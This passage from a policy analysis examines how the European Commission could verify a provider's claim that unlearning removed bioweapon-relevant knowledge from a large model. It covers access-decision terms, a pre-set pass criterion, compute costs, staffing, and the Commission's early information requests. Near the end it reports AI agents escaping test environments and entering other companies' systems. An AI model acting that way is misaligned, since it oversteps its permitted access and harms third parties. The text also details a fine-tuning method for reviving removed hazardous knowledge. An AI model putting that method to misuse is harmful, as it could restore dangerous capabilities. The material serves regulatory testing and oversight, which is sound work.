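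The industry group BSA objected that without logs a provider could not verify that the Commission had used its access only for the evaluation. CCIA Europe, another industry group, added that switching off logs could conflict with the provider's cybersecurity duties under Article 55 of the Act and with other laws. Both objections are reasonable, particularly if inspectors can copy files. A provider that discovers a theft shortly after an evaluation would need to know who had connected to its systems and how much data had left them.

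But a provider can record those things without recording what the inspectors typed. The Commission could order the provider to switch off logs of training text, exam questions and answers, and let it keep logs of connections, file transfers and computing time. BSA's own proposal for a jointly agreed logging protocol could produce this arrangement. The arrangement also fits the regulation, because keeping an exam secret would rarely require disabling the connection logs.

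Signatories to the Code have already accepted a similar restriction for other evaluators. Under Appendix 3.5, they may not undermine external evaluations by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission.

### The danger of a revived model

A successful relearning test produces a model that can again answer questions about dangerous biology. If this happens on the Commission's computers, the Commission will hold a more hazardous model than it received. A leak of that model could help people who would not have known how to restore the knowledge themselves.

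The test adds much less danger if the Commission runs it on the provider's machines. The provider may still have the original model from before the unlearning, which contains the knowledge that fine-tuning could restore. If the Commission trains only an adapter, it can delete the adapter afterwards and leave the unlearned weights unchanged.

The Commission can also limit the danger by fine-tuning the model on harmless biology first, and moving on to hazardous papers only if that fails to restore the removed knowledge. It could score the model on multiple-choice questions, without asking it to write out procedures, and stop fine-tuning once the score has clearly recovered.

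### When customers can fine-tune the model or download it

A fine-tuning test is hardest to justify for a closed model that customers can only prompt, because the provider can say that no user will ever be able to fine-tune it. The Commission could reply that fine-tuning also helps predict the effect of untried prompts, but that benefit was modest in the published experiments, and a court might not consider the test strictly necessary. The possibility that the model could be stolen is a better reason if the provider relies on unlearning to limit the harm a thief could do. If the provider relies only on the security of its systems, the Commission should examine those systems first.

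A provider that sells fine-tuning to customers cannot plausibly argue that a fine-tuning test is disproportionate, because the regulator would be doing only what any paying customer may do. An ordinary customer account may be enough for the test if the provider claims only that its unlearning withstands fine-tuning by customers, but not if the claim also covers people who steal the model's weights.

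Once a provider has published the weights, the Commission can download and fine-tune them without an access decision. Most of the security and trade-secret objections also disappear, and under the Commission's text of the Code, the signatory's duty to protect those weights ends. The Commission might still need the provider's help to obtain the original model. If the test recovers the unlearned knowledge, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

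The case for a test is therefore strongest when a provider already offers a model through an API and plans to publish the weights later. The Code mentions initially withholding the weights as a possible safety measure. Before the release, a failed test could still lead the provider to change its plans. The provider could ask the Commission to guard the weights carefully until then, but it could hardly object to the Commission fine-tuning a model that everyone will soon be able to fine-tune.

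## What an evaluation would require in practice

Suppose a provider sells access in the EU to a closed model with about a trillion weights. Customers can send it prompts but cannot fine-tune it. The provider claims in its Model Report that the biological risk would be acceptable even if somebody stole the weights, because unlearning has removed the knowledge useful for weapons. The provider and figures are invented, but the AI Office would face the same decisions with a real claim of this kind.

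### From the claim to an access decision

The Model Report does not say how much fine-tuning the model can withstand, so the AI Office first has to find out what the provider is claiming. In a request for information, it asks which unlearning method the provider used, which relearning tests the provider ran and whether the provider still has the weights from before the unlearning.

The provider replies that it kept the earlier weights. It says it fine-tuned the unlearned model once on biology papers and the score on WMDP-Bio did not rise. It claims the model would withstand training on up to 300 million tokens of public text, about 30,000 scientific papers at 10,000 tokens each. The AI Office decides that one run is too little evidence for this claim, consults the AI Board and drafts an access decision.

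The decision has to be specific, because the provider could use any gap in it to limit the test. It might contain these terms:

| Subject | What the decision would require |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Access to test whether fine-tuning within the provider's stated budget revives the knowledge |
| Model versions | The version that customers use and the version saved just before unlearning, each with a digital fingerprint of its weights |
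| Training control | Inspectors choose the text, batch size, learning rate and number of steps, and train either an adapter or all the weights |
| Filters | No screening of training text, no added examples, no blocking of trained models, and output filters off |
| Checkpoints | Inspectors can save and score the model after any step |
| Throughput | 32 H100 chips throughout, 256 for five days, and a full exam scored within ten minutes |
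| Duration | Access within 15 working days, then 30 working days of testing, with time lost to faults added back |
| Confidentiality | No logs of training text, exam questions or answers; the provider keeps logs of connections and file transfers |
| Disposal | Retrained models stay on isolated machines until the inspectors order their deletion |

A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The provider would record the fingerprints of the model's weight files when it receives the decision, and the inspectors would check them before each series of runs. Matching fingerprints would show that the weights did not change during the evaluation. The inspectors would also compare the model's answers with those of the public product, because the fingerprints don't show whether customers use the same weights.

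The European Commission may set throughput terms under the implementing regulation. Without them, a provider could meet every other requirement and still leave each training job in a queue for two days.

Thirty working days is longer than the 20 business days that the Code of Practice treats as the minimum for most evaluations. A relearning test needs the extra time because inspectors choose later attacks based on earlier results. The provider may ask for more time to set up access, but it must give reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission must then consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

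### A pass criterion fixed in advance

The inspectors should write down what counts as a pass before they see any results. Otherwise, they could keep testing until something looked like recovery, or stop as soon as the results matched their expectations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers do not have to disclose how they decide when to stop testing or what makes an evaluation conclusive. The Commission would be in a weak position to ask providers for this information if it had not settled the same points for its own test.

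In this case, the inspectors score every run on the public WMDP-Bio questions and choose the one with the best score. They then test the chosen model on 1,300 unpublished questions and count only that second score, because a run that did well on the public questions by luck is unlikely to do as well on new ones.

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.70 on the unpublished exam. It now scores 0.30. The criterion has two parts:

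A. score after training on harmless text − score before training ≤ 0.08

B. score after training on hazardous papers − comparison model's score after the same training ≤ 0.08

The limit of 0.08 is a fifth of the 0.40 that the unlearning removed. It is a judgement about how much recovery to tolerate, and a stricter regulator could choose a lower limit.

The exam also has a sampling error. For two scores near 0.30, the standard error of the difference is about

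√(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,300) ≈ 0.018

so the 95% margin is about 0.035 either way. The model clearly passes if the difference is below 0.045 and clearly fails if it is above 0.115. Between those figures, the inspectors would need more questions, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

Part A needs no comparison model if the harmless text is short and contains none of the answers. Part B needs one, and a good one would be hard to find. An open model of this size has probably learned the hazardous biology too, so the AI Office might have to use a much smaller model trained on filtered data. A larger model may learn faster because of its size, so failing part B alone would call for further tests, not refute the claim. Passing part B would be more informative, because it would mean the large model learned hardly any more from the papers than a small one that had never seen such material.

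The inspectors would also run the same attacks on a control copy in which they had suppressed a set of facts. A pass would count only if the attacks recovered those facts from the control copy.

### Computing power, memory and software

The amount of calculation in a training run is roughly

6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, which in many large models are a small part of the total. Reading a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations per active weight.

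If the model uses 49 billion of its trillion weights for each token, a run on the full 300 million tokens takes about 9 × 10^19 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about 60 hours. At an assumed rental price of €3 an hour, the run would cost about €180. It needs less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

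But a single chip could not hold the model. At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning of a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes of memory, which would fill 200 H100 chips and leave no working space. With an adapter, the original weights stay fixed and take only about two bytes each. The estimates below assume an adapter with at most 1% as many weights as the model.

| | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
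|---|---|---|
| Memory, without working space | 16 terabytes | 2.2 terabytes |
| H100 chips, with some working space | 256 | 32 |
| Calculation for the longest run | 61 chip-hours | 41 chip-hours |
| One saved checkpoint | 2 terabytes | Up to 20 gigabytes |
| Cost of reserving the chips for six weeks | €774,000 | €97,000 |

Training an adapter takes only about a third less computation than full fine-tuning, because the data still has to pass through the whole model, but it reduces memory use by far more. Inspectors can also load the main weights once and swap small adapters in and out, whereas each new full fine-tuning run has to reload the entire model.

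The inspectors need to test with both adapters and full fine-tuning, since a defence may resist only one. Reserving 32 chips for six weeks and 256 for five days would cost about €189,000. Twelve of the longest runs with adapters, three with full fine-tuning and 200 short runs on a million tokens each would take about 700 chip-hours. Repeating them on the original model and the control copy would bring the total to about 2,100 chip-hours, or 3% of the time reserved. Most of the rest would go to loading weights, scoring checkpoints, recovering from faults and waiting for the inspectors to decide what to try next.

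These are rough estimates based on an assumed model and price, and a real evaluation could easily cost several times as much. Even so, the computation itself appears to be a minor expense. Keeping a large group of connected chips available for weeks would be harder.

The inspectors also need software that can train a trillion-weight model across those chips. Providers write such code for their own models and hardware. If the Commission copied the weights to its own computers, its engineers might need weeks to get the model running before they could test anything. Working on the provider's system, where the software already runs, would be more practical.

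### How the test might go

In the first week, the inspectors check the fingerprints and confirm that the original model scores 0.70 on the unpublished exam. They add invented facts to a training file, and the model learns them at a normal speed, so the interface does not seem to weaken the training. They then try ten general biology texts at six learning rates. The best run scores 0.33, which is within the margin of error.

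The inspectors then train an adapter on harmless biology questions written in the same form as the exam, a step that a provider designing its own test might have skipped. At one of the higher learning rates, the score on the public questions peaks after 40 steps and then falls. The checkpoint from step 40 scores 0.52 on the unpublished exam, a gain of 0.22, which is nearly three times the limit in part A. The recovered share is 0.22 / 0.40 = 0.55.

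The model has failed, so the inspectors can stop before training it on hazardous papers and give up the five days on 256 chips.

If every attack had failed, the inspectors would have used the full six weeks. Their report would have listed each text, setting and score, so that readers could judge how hard the inspectors had tried.

### Evidence after the revived model is gone

The inspectors should delete the revived model soon after the test, but the provider must be able to dispute the result. If the inspectors keep the training text, the settings, the order of the examples and the software version, and the provider keeps the unlearned weights unchanged, an independent expert could repeat the 40 fine-tuning steps under supervision. For this model, the inspectors' records are nearly as sensitive as the adapter, since anyone who had stolen the weights could use them to recreate the revived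 model.

If the Commission wants to fine the provider, it must disclose the documents it mentions in its preliminary findings, although it may redact confidential information. The implementing regulation also has a stricter procedure for unredacted documents, which only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see. They may not pass the contents on to the provider. An expert retained by the provider could therefore check the exam questions and training instructions without showing them to the engineers who will build the next model. If that expert joins the provider or a competitor at any time up to three years after the investigation ends, both the expert and the provider must tell the Commission.

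The provider may have to store the unlearned model's weights for a long time, because a request for access restarts the five-year limitation period for fines. That period can run for up to ten years in total, or longer if the case goes to court. The access decision should therefore require the provider to keep the weights until the case closes, even if it withdraws the product earlier.

### Staff and outside experts

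An evaluation like this might take eight people three months. The team would need engineers who have trained very large models, biologists who can write and check the exam, a security specialist and a lawyer.

The unit responsible for the most advanced models is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 staff, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico, puts the number at 37. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as telling a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as an addition to the AI Office, but this may be the same unit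 because the number is so close to the others.

One relearning test would occupy more than a fifth of the unit's 36 staff for three months. The same people also have to monitor cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation across all the leading providers. Virkkunen said most of the staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That experience would help them secure the test, but it would be less useful for judging whether a question about a pathogen measures anything dangerous.

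The AI Office is recruiting 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, which would bring its total staff to about 165, according to Forkast. That is still well below what some outside researchers recommend. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, calls for at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

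More money would not solve the problem quickly. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that few AI experts have European nationality and that many of them leave for better pay in the United States or prefer other European cities to Brussels. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal.

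Outside experts could supply the missing skills. The Commission's standard way to choose them, under Article 4 of the implementing regulation, is an open call with published selection criteria. It may also use the call to build a standing list, then appoint people from that list without a new selection procedure. Alternatively, it can use public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

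Appointing experts directly from the panel is probably the fastest route. The panel has 60 members, according to the news site Arab48. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen convened it on 9 October 2026 to discuss recent incidents with AI agents. But a panel member who can advise on biological risk may never have fine-tuned a large model, and an engineer with that experience may have gained it at one of the companies under evaluation, which could raise doubts about their independence.

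The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler. The European Commission identifies him as Professor Abate, a computer scientist from the University of Oxford. He could help design the statistical side of a relearning test, but the Office would still need people to run it.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The Commission probably sent its first requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. That date fits what Virkkunen told Euractiv, that the Commission had first used its powers that week, in an interview published on 26 August as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman confirmed the same day that more than 30 companies had already received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies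 get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The first requests were therefore sent before 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. That date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how much access they give to external evaluators. The answers could show which providers rely on unlearning to limit the damage if a model is stolen, and whether any outsider has been able to test the unlearning by fine-tuning the model.

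The requests that Mätzler describes were titled "Simple request for information", the mildest form available. If a company does not answer one, the Commission can send a second request that carries the threat of a fine, according to Euractiv. It did not need to do so in the first round. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that every company had replied by 9 November and the AI Office was analysing the answers.

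On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

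Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* pointed out that the Commission had so far only requested information from the two companies and had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, although some news reports in October called its inquiries an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to incidents that happen while a company is still testing a model. That dispute would not affect an evaluation in the hypothetical case, because the model is already on the market.

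No access decision under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026, although the European Commission could have adopted one without announcing it. Its stated approach suggests such decisions will come late in a case. The Commission calls informal technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice", and Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that the first formal step is always a request for information. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed a different approach, in which EU safety teams would work inside the leading AI companies. Such a team could start a relearning test much sooner than one negotiating each form of access from Brussels.
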